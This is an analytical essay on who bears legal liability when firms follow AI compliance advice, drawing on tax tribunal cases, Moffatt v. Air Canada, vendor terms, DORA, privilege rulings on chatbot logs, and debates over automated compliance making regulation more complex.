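British tribunals have been fairly kind to lay people who used AI in tax disputes, but in two 2025 cases the taxpayers still had to pay. Mr Gunnarsson, a company director, had claimed pandemic support meant for the self-employed, and later defended the claim with cases that an AI chatbot had invented. The tax authority won in the Upper Tribunal. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*, the judge warned against relying on AI without checking but did not consider Gunnarsson "highly culpable", since he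 had no legal training and might not have known that the cases were fictitious. In *Zzaman v HMRC*, the First-tier Tribunal called a taxpayer's use of AI "logical and reasonable", McLaughlin (2025) notes in *Using AI For HMRC Disputes*, but it dismissed his appeal and he had to pay the £2,501 in dispute.

That sympathy may not last. Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again* describes a Mr Rafique, who also cited invented authorities. The tribunal took no further action because there was no evidence that he knew AI could invent them, but it warned him that ignorance would not excuse him a second time. A firm that has already had one bad answer from its AI adviser would be in a similar position. As stories of invented cases spread, courts may also expect people to know about the risk the first time.

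Professionals have less of an excuse for following an AI adviser, but their clients don't necessarily suffer for it. In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), the tax authority asked the tribunal to throw out the appeal of a taxpayer whose accountants had used AI without verifying its output. Ross Martin's *Accountants' misuse of AI in FTT case* reports that the tribunal saw serious risks to the fairness of the proceedings but let the appeal continue. This partly supports the idea that a client may rely on a qualified person who relied on AI, although the tribunal was deciding a procedural question, not a penalty.

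In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Smith and Commissioner of Taxation* (2026) considered whether a dog breeder facing tax penalties had been careless or reckless about the tax. It dealt separately with the use of AI to prepare documents for the tribunal. An Australian employment case comes closer to the question of following AI advice. A software developer named Wibmer used AI as a "collaborator" on messages to his employer, which then dismissed him. Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* quotes the Fair Work Commission's finding that AI seemed to have given him "a false sense of security" about whether the messages were appropriate. The commission treated the AI's influence as an explanation for his conduct, but still held him responsible and upheld the dismissal.

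American courts have mostly dealt with the same problem of invented citations. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* discusses *Clinco*, a 2026 Tax Court case, as a warning to tax professionals. In another Tax Court case, *Khoja*, the judge questioned an IRS lawyer about apparent AI use in a motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*.

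### Wrong advice from the government

The government is often not bound by its own advice. Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, he followed it, and he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them, and Congress had not authorised Richmond's. If mistaken advice could create a right to payment, officials could in effect change the law by giving it.

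Richmond did what a careful person should do, but his adviser relied on outdated law, an error AI advisers also make. The decision covers claims for money from the federal government, and the Court left open whether official advice could ever protect someone in other kinds of case. Even so, a business that followed an official chatbot such as New York City's can take little hope from it.

Private companies get no such protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, Mr Moffatt, about discounted bereavement fares. Bahr, a German lawyer, reads the ruling as making a company fully liable for its chatbot's statements. An airline can pay for its mistakes with its own money, whereas *Richmond* was decided on the question of who may spend public money. That constitutional reason is respectable, but it leaves a person who relies on wrong advice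 worse off if the advice came from the government than if it came from an airline.

Official advice can still reduce a penalty. American law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. In a British case that VATupdate (2024) summarises, a tribunal reduced penalties for late VAT returns to zero, partly because the tax authority had wrongly told the business that it needed "opening balances". But the taxpayer must have understood the advice correctly. In a case described in Taxation's *Taxpayer's misplaced belief was no excuse* (2025), the tax authority had told a man that he didn't need to complete a return. He took this to mean that he would never need to complete one again, and the tribunal did not excuse him.

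Automated guidance makes such misunderstandings more likely. In *Automated Legal Guidance*, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky (2020) studied the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that uses taxpayers' answers to a series of questions to show how the law applies to them. They found that it sometimes presents unsettled or complicated law as a simple rule without disclosing the simplification, which they call "simplexity". The simplified answer can favour either the taxpayer or the government, and it doesn't bind the IRS.

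Blank and Osofsky are particularly concerned about inequality. A wealthy taxpayer can buy a formal opinion from a professional and use it as a defence against penalties. Someone who can't afford one may use the free official tool, get a more confident answer and have weaker protection if it is wrong. In 2021, the IRS partly fixed a related problem by saying it would consider a taxpayer's reasonable reliance on its published FAQs when deciding on penalties. The same policy would make sense for its automated tools, provided they give users a dated copy of their questions and the tool's answers.

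### Should careful users have a defence?

The best argument for a defence is that the present rules favour people who can afford professional advice. Felicity Harber, whose 2023 case was one of the first in Britain to involve invented citations, had not paid an accountant or solicitor for tax advice because it would have been "expensive", according to Kingsley Napley. A richer taxpayer who bought the same wrong answer from a professional could have had an excuse. That difference is hard to justify if an AI adviser is about as accurate as the professional, which may already be true for some questions.

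A defence could also encourage firms to consult AI advisers. Under the current rules, a firm that does so gets little credit for trying to comply, and it creates a record that may later show it knew about a risk. Some firms might reasonably decide that it is safer not to ask. A penalty also can't deter a mistake that the firm had no realistic way of catching.

One argument against a defence is that asking an AI adviser is so cheap. Suppose that a law does apply to a firm, and each time the firm asks, the adviser has an 11 per cent chance of wrongly answering that it doesn't. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one such answer in ten attempts is

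1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69,

or 69 per cent. Visiting ten lawyers would cost a fortune, but asking ten times takes a few minutes. A firm could then save the convenient answer and delete the others. Regulators could require it to produce the whole history, though they might never learn about conversations on an employee's own phone.

A defence for firms that follow an AI adviser would also weaken their incentive to check its advice. If a firm could secure the defence by taking a few prescribed steps, it would have no financial reason to do more, even when a further check was cheap and the possible harm was serious. If many firms used the same model, they could all make the same mistake and all be excused, and the people they harmed could hold nobody responsible.

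"Careful" would also be hard to define. Williams argues that when evidence about AI tools is missing, legal institutions respond with procedures such as training and review duties, which leave evaluating AI to the people least able to do it. A defence that required the office manager to understand her AI adviser's "capabilities and limitations" would have the same flaw, since even the vendor might not know the adviser's error rate on Illinois employment law.

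A reduced penalty seems better than a full excuse. The Australian tribunal's 85 per cent reduction for Munkayilar is a reasonable model because it gave him credit for trying but still left him something to pay. To qualify for a reduction, a firm could be required to show that it gave the adviser the relevant facts, kept all of its questions and the answers, read the cited provisions, and corrected the breach promptly after discovering it. Legislators could also protect users of officially approved tools, but that would raise separate problems.

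These conditions would help a firm whose adviser misread a statute. They would do less for the office manager, who never mentioned the employee in Chicago because she didn't know it mattered. A regulator could treat that as a failure to give the relevant facts, or consider whether a competent adviser would have asked where her employees worked. The second approach would be fairer to small firms and would require regulators to judge the AI adviser's questions as well as its answers.

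## Can a firm pass responsibility to its vendor or auditor?

A firm can pay others to do its compliance work, but it usually can't make them answer to the regulator for the result. If the reliance defence fails, as it probably would for AI advice, the firm pays the penalty. It can then try to recover the money from whoever supplied the advice, but standard software contracts let it recover very little.

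### Five parties and one mistake

Suppose the furniture maker's adviser runs on a general language model, which a software vendor has combined with a library of laws. The vendor forgot to remove Colorado's repealed act, so the adviser tells the office manager that her firm is exempt. An auditor later examines the firm's compliance procedures and finds nothing wrong, but a regulator then discovers the breach.

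| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it promises | What it may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model does in tests, but nothing about this firm | The model | Access to the model, not accuracy | Usually up to a year's fees, to the vendor |
| Software vendor | Which laws are in its library | The library, and what the adviser asks users | Software that works as documented | Usually up to a year's fees, to the firm |
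| Regulated party | Its own staff, habits and records | Whether to follow the advice | Compliance itself | The whole penalty, plus any damages |
| Auditor | The evidence it examines | Its tests and its opinion | An opinion on particular controls | Depends on its contract and on negligence law |
| Regulator | The rules and its plans for enforcing them | Guidance and penalties | Little, since its own advice often doesn't bind it | Usually nothing |

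An auditor promises less than many clients assume. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at IANS Research, points out that a SOC 2 report covers specific controls over a limited period and was never meant to guarantee security. An auditor who tested whether the furniture maker followed its written procedures could truthfully report that it did, even though the procedures relied on a repealed act. If an audit report is flawed, as critics allege of those that Delve's clients received, the companies that relied on it may still be liable.

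### What the contracts promise

Vanta, which sells compliance software, advertises that customers can "Get compliant quickly and painlessly with automation". But in its terms of service, last revised in June 2025, Vanta accepts no responsibility for a customer's compliance programme and calls its services "only tools" for meeting duties that belong solely to the customer. It doesn't warrant that its AI's output is accurate, and customers must decide whether the output is suitable before using it.

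This duty would be awkward for the office manager, who buys the advice largely because she can't judge for herself what is suitable.

Vanta promises that its software will work broadly as the documentation describes, but if it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is a repair or replacement. When a customer orders an audit alongside the software, an independent firm carries it out under a separate agreement, and Vanta takes no responsibility for the quality of the audit.

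Vendors face similar terms from the companies that supply their models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a vendor that builds on Anthropic's models must evaluate whether the output suits its purpose, including whether a person should review it. The vendor must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that the output is accurate or complete.

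Both companies cap most of their liability at the fees the customer paid over 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to its promise to defend paying customers, with some exclusions, against claims that its service or output violates someone's intellectual property. A developer can therefore accept uncapped liability for what a model produces. Accuracy is harder to guarantee because it depends on the user's question and on facts that only the user knows, but Anthropic's promise weakens the argument that nobody could take responsibility for AI output.

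A contract can even shift liability from the vendor to the customer. Vanta's terms require customers to defend the company against outside claims that their use of its services broke the law. Under the same terms, the furniture maker might have to pay a vendor's lawyers as well as its own if a rejected applicant sued both companies.

Both sets of terms are standard. A large customer may be able to negotiate better ones, but a firm with 40 employees probably can't.

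### When the fine exceeds the cap

Suppose a company with $1 billion in global revenue pays a vendor $100,000 a year, on terms like Vanta's. The vendor's AI misreads a rule on personal data, the company follows the advice, and a European regulator fines it. IANS Research notes that fines under the EU's data protection law can reach 4 per cent of global revenue, which here would be $40 million. Suppose the regulator settles for a quarter of that, or $10 million. The most that the company could recover is

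$100,000 / $10,000,000 = 1 per cent

of the fine, leaving it to pay $9.9 million.

A firm may well recover nothing from its vendor. The vendor could argue that the fine is an indirect loss, or point to the clause in which the customer accepted sole responsibility for compliance. The liability cap also depends on the fees paid in the 12 months before the first event that led to the claim. A customer that paid monthly and received the bad advice in its third month would have a cap of only two or three months' fees.

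Vanta's customers also have only one year to bring a claim after it arises. Compliance mistakes can stay hidden much longer, as Starling's did for five and a half years, so a claim could expire before the customer knew it had one. A customer that went to arbitration and lost would have to pay Vanta's reasonable legal fees.

The cap doesn't protect Vanta from liability for gross negligence, fraud or intentional misconduct. A vendor that knew its library contained a repealed law and left it there might lose the protection of a similar cap, but the customer would have to prove what the vendor knew.

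### Outsourcing by financial firms

Financial regulation is more explicit than most law about whether a firm can pass on responsibility. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms that use digital services. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these firms remain "fully responsible" at all times for complying with the act and with financial services law. A bank may pay another company to report serious computer incidents to the authorities, but it remains responsible for the reports.

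A technology provider questioned whether the contract requirements in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) were relevant to it, since it was already subject to a separate EU law on cybersecurity. EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, replied that a financial firm's duties under DORA "cannot be delegated".

DORA also gives firms some control over their suppliers. Before signing a contract, a firm must investigate the supplier and check for conflicts of interest. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must set precise performance targets and give the firm unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. An AI compliance adviser could count as such a service, because DORA counts a function as important if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with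 financial law. Vanta's standard terms don't mention inspections, so a bank that used its product for an important function would probably need a separate agreement.

A right to inspect a supplier is less useful to a firm that wouldn't know what to look for. DORA lets the smallest firms agree to leave inspections to an independent third party, but the supplier appoints that third party, which therefore has a reason to please the supplier. DORA also gives European supervisors direct oversight of suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. A specialist compliance vendor is unlikely to be big enough to qualify for this oversight, but a model developer might be if enough banks bought from it.

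Under the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, an investment firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. Its senior managers can't delegate their own responsibility through outsourcing.

The furniture maker isn't a financial firm, so it has the same basic responsibility without DORA's rights against suppliers.

### What directors have to oversee

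Directors can delegate compliance work but not the duty to oversee it. In the EU, this applies even to small financial firms that qualify for DORA's simplified regime. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the rule that the management body of such a firm bears overall responsibility for its framework for managing technology risk. The firm may hire an outside company to verify its compliance with the framework, but the firm remains responsible for the verification.

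American directors face a looser standard. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, the leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Shareholders who sue over a failure of oversight must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring compliance, or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

Under this test, a board is far more likely to be liable for having no monitoring system than for having a bad one. A board that bought an AI adviser and never asked how anyone would learn of its mistakes could be liable, but one that received a reassuring quarterly report probably would not be, even if the same adviser had written the report. Boards therefore have a stronger legal reason to request reports than to find out who checked them.

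### The chatbot that supposedly answered for itself

Air Canada tried to pass responsibility to the software itself. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought full-price tickets, applied within a week, and later learned that the airline didn't accept retroactive applications.

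Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what he should have paid.

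The Air Canada decision is weak evidence that disclosing the risk of error gives an organisation only limited protection, though Blanchard and colleagues cite it as a sign of this. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers had no terms to assess. A company with a clear warning and a signed contract might do better.

The case was also a small claim by a customer, not a penalty from a regulator. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on a company that owed him a duty of care. If the furniture maker sued its vendor on the same grounds, the vendor would reply that the firm had agreed in writing to check the output, so relying on it unchecked would seem much less reasonable. Although the case helps people whom a firm misinforms, it therefore does little for a firm that has itself received bad advice.

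### Records that could reconstruct a decision

A firm has to show what happened if it wants to recover anything from a vendor or persuade a regulator to reduce a penalty. It can't do this by asking the AI adviser the same question again, because the same input can produce different outputs, as Vanta's terms acknowledge.

| Record | Why it matters | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and any attached documents | Shows which facts the adviser had | The firm |
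| The date, product and model version | The vendor may have changed the model since | The vendor |
| The retrieved passages and the version of the law they came from | Shows whether the library or the model was at fault | The vendor |
| The full answer, with citations and warnings | A later answer may differ | Both |
| Who checked the answer, and against what | Shows whether approval meant more than a click | The firm |
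| What the firm did next | Connects the advice to the breach | The firm |

The vendor may hold the records that would show it was at fault, so a firm should secure access to them before signing the contract. Even complete records would show only the model's inputs and outputs, not how it arrived at the answer.

### Are these records private?

American law protects some legal communications and documents from disclosure to opponents and prosecutors. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation.

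In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner, the former head of a financial company, had used Claude to work on his defence after learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. Heppner had also acted on his own initiative. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged, and any privileged information he had typed into Claude lost its protection. Rakoff left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use the chatbot.

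Courts in two civil cases have been more favorable to users. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court protected a plaintiff's AI-assisted material as work product. It reasoned that disclosure removes the protection only if the material is likely to reach an opponent, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons" (quoted in NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*). A Colorado court agreed with that reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026, but Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* notes that the case didn't directly concern whether the plaintiff had to hand over his prompts.

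Differences between the cases explain part of the conflict that Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes among these rulings. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* notes that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, while courts in criminal cases have focused on protecting lawyers' thinking. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (late October 2026) adds that most of the rulings protecting AI-assisted material involved either people representing themselves or a state rule that expressly covers what a party prepares.

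Neither line of cases would help the office manager much. When she asks which hiring laws apply, she isn't talking to a lawyer and nobody is threatening to sue, so even the reasoning in *Warner* probably wouldn't protect her question. A business account might not help either. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* says Rakoff didn't decide whether using a closed company system would change the result, but Gunderson Dettmer warns that confidential settings don't create privilege by themselves.

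Deleting the conversations is also risky. National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record* advises companies to preserve relevant AI records once they reasonably expect litigation or an investigation. In a 2025 copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

A firm can take sensitive questions, such as whether it has already broken the law, to a lawyer first and let the lawyer decide whether to use AI. This reduces the risk that the firm's own records will hurt it. For routine questions, keeping the records is probably better. They are unlikely to hurt a firm that asked, checked and acted on the answer. They do the most damage to a firm that received a correct warning and ignored it, and the case for protecting that firm is weak.

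### Is there an accountability gap?

In compliance, the law usually puts the duty on the regulated party, whether it relied on an AI adviser, an accountant or some other method. This means the law usually doesn't leave the accountability gap that critics of automated decisions often worry about, in which software causes harm and nobody answers for it.

There is also a gap between the party that must pay for the breach and the party that could most easily have prevented it. The furniture maker didn't put the repealed act in the vendor's library and couldn't remove it. It could have checked the legislature's website, but every other customer would have had to do the same. If the vendor has 1,000 customers and a proper check costs each of them $200, they would spend $200,000 in total to avoid a mistake that the vendor could fix once.

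The best reason to leave liability with the firm is that it protects the people the rules are for. A rejected applicant who didn't get an explanation can complain to the employer without having to find out which of several software companies made the mistake. The employer also knows facts that no vendor does, such as how its managers really choose whom to interview. If a vendor took on all the liability, the employer would have less reason to report those facts accurately. A firm might also choose a vendor with no money to pay fines or compensation.

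Vendors can argue that accepting more liability would raise their prices. Vanta states in its terms that its fees would have been "substantially higher" if it had done so. Small firms might then be unable to afford the software and go back to guessing how to comply.

The case for sharing liability is that a cap gives the vendor too little reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $3,000 a year, and an outdated library gives each a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 penalty. Hiring a lawyer to keep the library current would cost the vendor $100,000 a year and prevent all the penalties.

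| Rule | Vendor's expected liability without the lawyer | Does liability alone justify the lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | 10 × $3,000 = $30,000 | No |
| Vendor pays a quarter of each penalty | 10 × $12,500 = $125,000 | Yes |
| Vendor pays every penalty in full | 10 × $50,000 = $500,000 | Yes |

The lawyer would save customers five times what she costs, but under the cap the vendor makes more money by not hiring her. Making the vendor pay a quarter of the penalties would be enough to make hiring her worthwhile, and each firm would still pay three-quarters, which gives it a strong reason to supply accurate facts. Her salary would add $100 a year to each customer's price. Even without liability, the vendor might hire her for fear of losing customers, but that pressure is weak when customers don't discover their mistakes for years.

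The vendor's share of responsibility should depend on what it controlled. It is clearly responsible for an outdated library. If the adviser asked where the firm's employees worked and the office manager left out Chicago, the firm should bear the loss. If the adviser never asked, the vendor is partly responsible, since adding the question once would have helped every customer.

Shared errors are the main difficulty. The calculation assumes that about ten customers are penalised in a year. If one mistake put all 1,000 in breach, a quarter of the penalties would come to $12.5 million, more than four times the vendor's annual revenue of $3 million. The vendor would probably go bankrupt, and its customers would recover little. A law that made vendors share liability would therefore also need to require insurance, and insurers would want to know how often the adviser is wrong before setting a price.

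## Will cheap automated compliance make rules more complex?

Legislators may write different rules once they expect software to handle compliance. Some legal scholars welcome this because useful regulation would become easier to pass. But needlessly complicated regulation could also become easier to pass, and firms could become more dependent on AI advisers.

### The case for "compliance zero"

*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". Ohm, who teaches law at Georgetown, reasons that most compliance work is fairly routine legal work. American law schools train compliance specialists in about a year, compared with three for lawyers. He argues that if AI can do some of what lawyers do, it should take over compliance work more easily. He reviews the EU's AI Act and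 concludes that AI can at least partly automate every duty that critics call burdensome, because the duties mostly involve reading long texts, summarising data and writing documents.

Ohm expects small firms to benefit as well as large ones, through cheap consultancies that use AI to handle many kinds of regulation. Opponents of a new rule would then no longer have one of their standard objections, the cost of complying. They could still argue that the rule solves no important problem or favours particular companies, and Ohm expects many proposals to fail for reasons like these.

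Ohm's prediction covers only the work of complying, not the changes that a rule demands. If a city bans facial recognition, its police have to dismantle their system and find other ways to investigate, and he leaves out that expense. Even the work he counts may be a small part of a firm's costs, since one estimate puts regulatory tasks at 1.34 per cent of an average firm's labour costs. If the furniture maker spends $60,000 a year on each of its 40 employees, that is about $32,000 a year, or roughly half the cost of one employee.

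Ohm also gives too little weight to the cost of checking. If an AI adviser answers 20 questions for free but a lawyer charges $200 to review each answer, the firm still pays $4,000. Without the review, the firm would probably act on about two wrong answers, given how the best systems did in the AI Act challenge. Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI proves too unreliable even for compliance work, the case for regulating AI becomes stronger. That may be true, but it wouldn't help the furniture maker if legislators had already passed a complicated hiring law on the assumption that complying was free.

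### Rules that wait for a tool

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases, a claim they call "fairly modest". They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They point out that some costs will not fall much. Software can't physically guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer releases a model.

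One proposal treats timing as the main problem. If a rule takes effect before AI can do the compliance work, firms pay the full cost in the meantime. The proposal would add an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until an adequate tool exists.

Their example is an invented law that fines anyone who exports certain AI models without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that would substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Experts currently have to judge whether a model is covered largely by hand, which a small developer might not be able to afford. The trigger delays the law until one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system meets four conditions. The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

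| Condition | What the tool must do | What the condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Determine whether the law covers a model | What it costs to obey the law afterwards |
| Accuracy | Miss at most 1% of covered models and wrongly flag at most 1% of the others | How anyone would establish these rates |
| Price | Be available to all regulated firms on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation | How many evaluations a firm needs |
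| Summary | Produce an easily interpretable summary for a person to review | Whether anyone reviews it |

The price cap is low compared with the cost of training a covered model, which is at least $10 million. One evaluation would add at most 0.1 per cent to that cost, and ten would add at most 1 per cent.

The accuracy limits are less strict than they look. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which the law covers ten. A tool that just meets both limits would correctly flag 9.9 of the ten on average, but would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 990, which is another 9.9. Half of the flagged models would be ones the law doesn't cover. That may be tolerable if a false alarm only leads to expert review, but the developer would then still have to pay for the experts.

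The limit on missed models would also be hard to verify, because confirming an error rate that low takes about 300 correct answers in a row. There may never be 300 covered models to test, so the Secretary would have to rely on artificial tests or a looser standard of proof.

In a shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier present the trigger as a bargain in which people who want regulation agree to wait and people who fear it commit to accepting it later. They admit that the sample clause doesn't require the Secretary to make the determination, so a government hostile to regulation could delay the law for years, though legislators could add a deadline. The clause also doesn't provide for suspending the law if the tool later stops working or its vendor closes.

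A trigger can also delay a law too long if a danger appears before the compliance tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier think the two will often appear together, since an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. This is plausible for the risks of advanced AI but not for regulation in general. Crude software that ranks job applicants can discriminate against them, and they would go unprotected until the compliance tool was good enough to trigger the law.

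Triggers could also encourage complexity. If nobody must obey a rule until software can handle it, legislators have less reason to make the rule simple enough for people to follow on their own. The sample clause requires an easily interpretable summary of the tool's analysis but doesn't require the law itself to be easy to interpret.

### Rewarding firms that use approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators could reward firms that properly use an approved tool. The mildest reward would be fewer or less intrusive inspections. A stronger one would be to presume that the firm complied unless the regulator showed otherwise. The strongest would be to treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block lawsuits for negligence.

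The proposal includes several safeguards. A firm would lose the benefit if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or manipulated it into a favourable finding. The tools should resist manipulation, and regulators should be confident that the tools achieve the intended results in real use. To keep prices down, regulators might grant approval only when several vendors have adequate tools.

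This would help the office manager with her biggest problem, her inability to judge an adviser's accuracy, because a regulator with a testing budget could judge it once for every firm. But the safeguard against incomplete information could exclude her for not mentioning the employee in Chicago, unless regulators approved only tools that ask where employees work.

Requiring several vendors keeps prices competitive but doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. If an error in an approved tool led 1,000 employers to believe they owed applicants no explanation, conclusive protection for its users would prevent the applicants from suing any of them for negligence. A presumption that evidence can overturn is safer. Lighter inspections of users are safer still, as long as regulators continue to inspect some at random. Otherwise, regulators would look least at the firms where a mistake in the tool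 would show up.

### How cheap compliance could feed complexity

Ohm warns that if legislators are careless, compliance zero could lead to laws that are "more complex and technocratic and beyond human comprehension". His warning is part of a longer argument, in which cheap compliance weakens firms' resistance to complicated rules, so legislators pass more of them. People find these rules harder to check, so they rely more on AI, which makes the next complicated rule easier to accept.

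As an illustration with invented figures, suppose firms start to lobby hard against new rules once compliance costs them $20,000 a year. At $200 a rule, they will tolerate 100 rules. If AI cuts the cost to $20 a rule, they will tolerate 1,000. But suppose checking the AI's advice on one rule against an independent source still costs $50. Checking the advice on all 1,000 rules would cost $50,000, compared with $5,000 for 100 rules. Firms would probably check a much smaller share of the advice, even though each answer was as easy to check as before.

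The example assumes that legislators add as many rules as they have room for, which they may not. It also assumes that checking doesn't get cheaper. If the cost of checking fell to $5 a rule, checking all 1,000 would cost the same $5,000 as before. Whether the feedback occurs therefore depends partly on how quickly independent checking gets cheaper compared with advice.

A German copyright case is a small example of AI enlarging a duty. The non-profit LAION compiled the web addresses of billions of images, which developers used to train image generators. German law allows copying for data mining, but outside scientific research a copyright owner can forbid it with a "machine readable" notice. Expert commentary had largely focused on robots.txt, a file of standard instructions for programs that collect web pages. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that ordinary terms of service could also count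 as machine readable, because language models can now read them.

Ohm cites the case as evidence that AI can automate compliance. The case also supports the feedback argument, because the court read the law to require a company to look for a prohibition in any website's prose instead of in one standard file. A company could hardly do this for billions of images without a language model. The case shows that a duty can grow without new legislation, though one trial court's reasoning doesn't establish a trend.

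Vendors could strengthen the feedback too. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation but at What Cost* claims that the maker of TurboTax, the American tax software, has a vested interest in a complex tax code and lobbied against a Californian scheme to spare people from filing returns. Sellers of AI compliance advisers would have a similar interest in complex rules.

### What tax software did

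Americans have already been through a milder version of this change with tax software. Zelenak (2010), in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era*, argues that the software removed a valuable limit on how complex Congress could make tax law. People who did their taxes by hand or paid an accountant by the hour would have complained loudly about long calculations. Once computers did the arithmetic, Congress could require almost any calculation it liked.

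His two main examples are the alternative minimum tax (AMT), which makes people work out their tax a second time under different rules and pay the higher amount, and phase-outs, which shrink a tax benefit as income rises. In 1975, for instance, a worker with an income of $4,000 could get a $400 credit, which fell by 10 cents for each extra dollar of income and disappeared at $8,000. One phase-out is easy to calculate, but several can apply to the same person.

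| Tax year | Share of individual returns prepared on a computer | Complexity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 13% | Few phase-outs, though a 1986 law had just added some |
| 1997 | 67% | Congress created new benefits for children, education and saving, each with its own phase-out |
| 2001 | 80% | 1.3 million people owed the AMT |
| 2006 | 89% | 4.0 million people owed the AMT, and phase-outs affected more than 70 million of 138 million returns |

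Zelenak objects that the tax system became a "black box" even though the software worked. A couple in the 25 per cent tax bracket might expect to keep $750 of an extra $1,000. If the phase-out of their child tax credit costs them another 5 per cent, they keep only $700, and they may never learn why. Some people bought hybrid cars for a widely advertised tax credit and later found that the alternative minimum tax had cancelled it. People can't judge whether their tax is fair if they don't know how the government calculates it.

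This precedent is suggestive, but Zelenak concedes that it would probably be impossible to prove that software caused the complexity. Some of his own evidence counts against that claim. Congress created phase-outs in 1954 and 1975, before the earliest tax software. It created two of the phase-outs he criticises most harshly in 1990, when the industry giant H&R Block was only starting to test software in its offices. Rules that allow a deduction only above a certain percentage of income are about as awkward to calculate, but they didn't spread in the same way. Zelenak thinks this is because they didn't serve Congress's aims of raising some people's taxes without announcing it and limiting new benefits to people on lower incomes. If so, software may have made the phase-outs easier to tolerate, but it wasn't why Congress created them.

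The alternative minimum tax (AMT) is also an awkward example. It grew after 2001 mostly because Congress cut the ordinary income tax without cutting the AMT to match, so the AMT became the higher of the two for more people. Software may explain why so few of them complained about the calculations. But in 2017, long after software had replaced calculation by hand, Congress reversed the trend and sharply reduced the number of people who owed the AMT.

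Benzarti and Wallossek (2023) found in *Rising Income Tax Complexity* that tax codes have grown longer since the 1980s in the United States, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada and Morocco. This fits Zelenak's argument, but the growth could also have another cause that these countries share, such as a growing number of social programmes run through the tax system. They didn't compare countries by when taxpayers adopted software.

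Tax software helps a lot with arithmetic but only modestly with keeping records, which allows a better test. If software causes complexity, rules that need long calculations should have multiplied faster than rules that need detailed records, and the gap should have opened earlier in countries that adopted software earlier. AI could make both kinds of rules easier to follow, because it can also read contracts and sort receipts. It could therefore affect legislation more than tax software did, if tax software affected it at all.

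Easier calculation can also lead to better rules. Until 1983, American tax law let people work out interest on some loans with a shortcut called the Rule of 78s, which was easy but inaccurate. Hewlett-Packard brought out a mass-market financial calculator in 1982, and the tax authority withdrew the shortcut for most purposes the next year. Zelenak doubts that this was a coincidence. He looked for similar improvements from tax software and found no convincing ones. AI might allow some, for example rules that fit a small firm's real risks instead of exempting every firm with fewer than 50 employees.

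### Would anyone still resist complexity?

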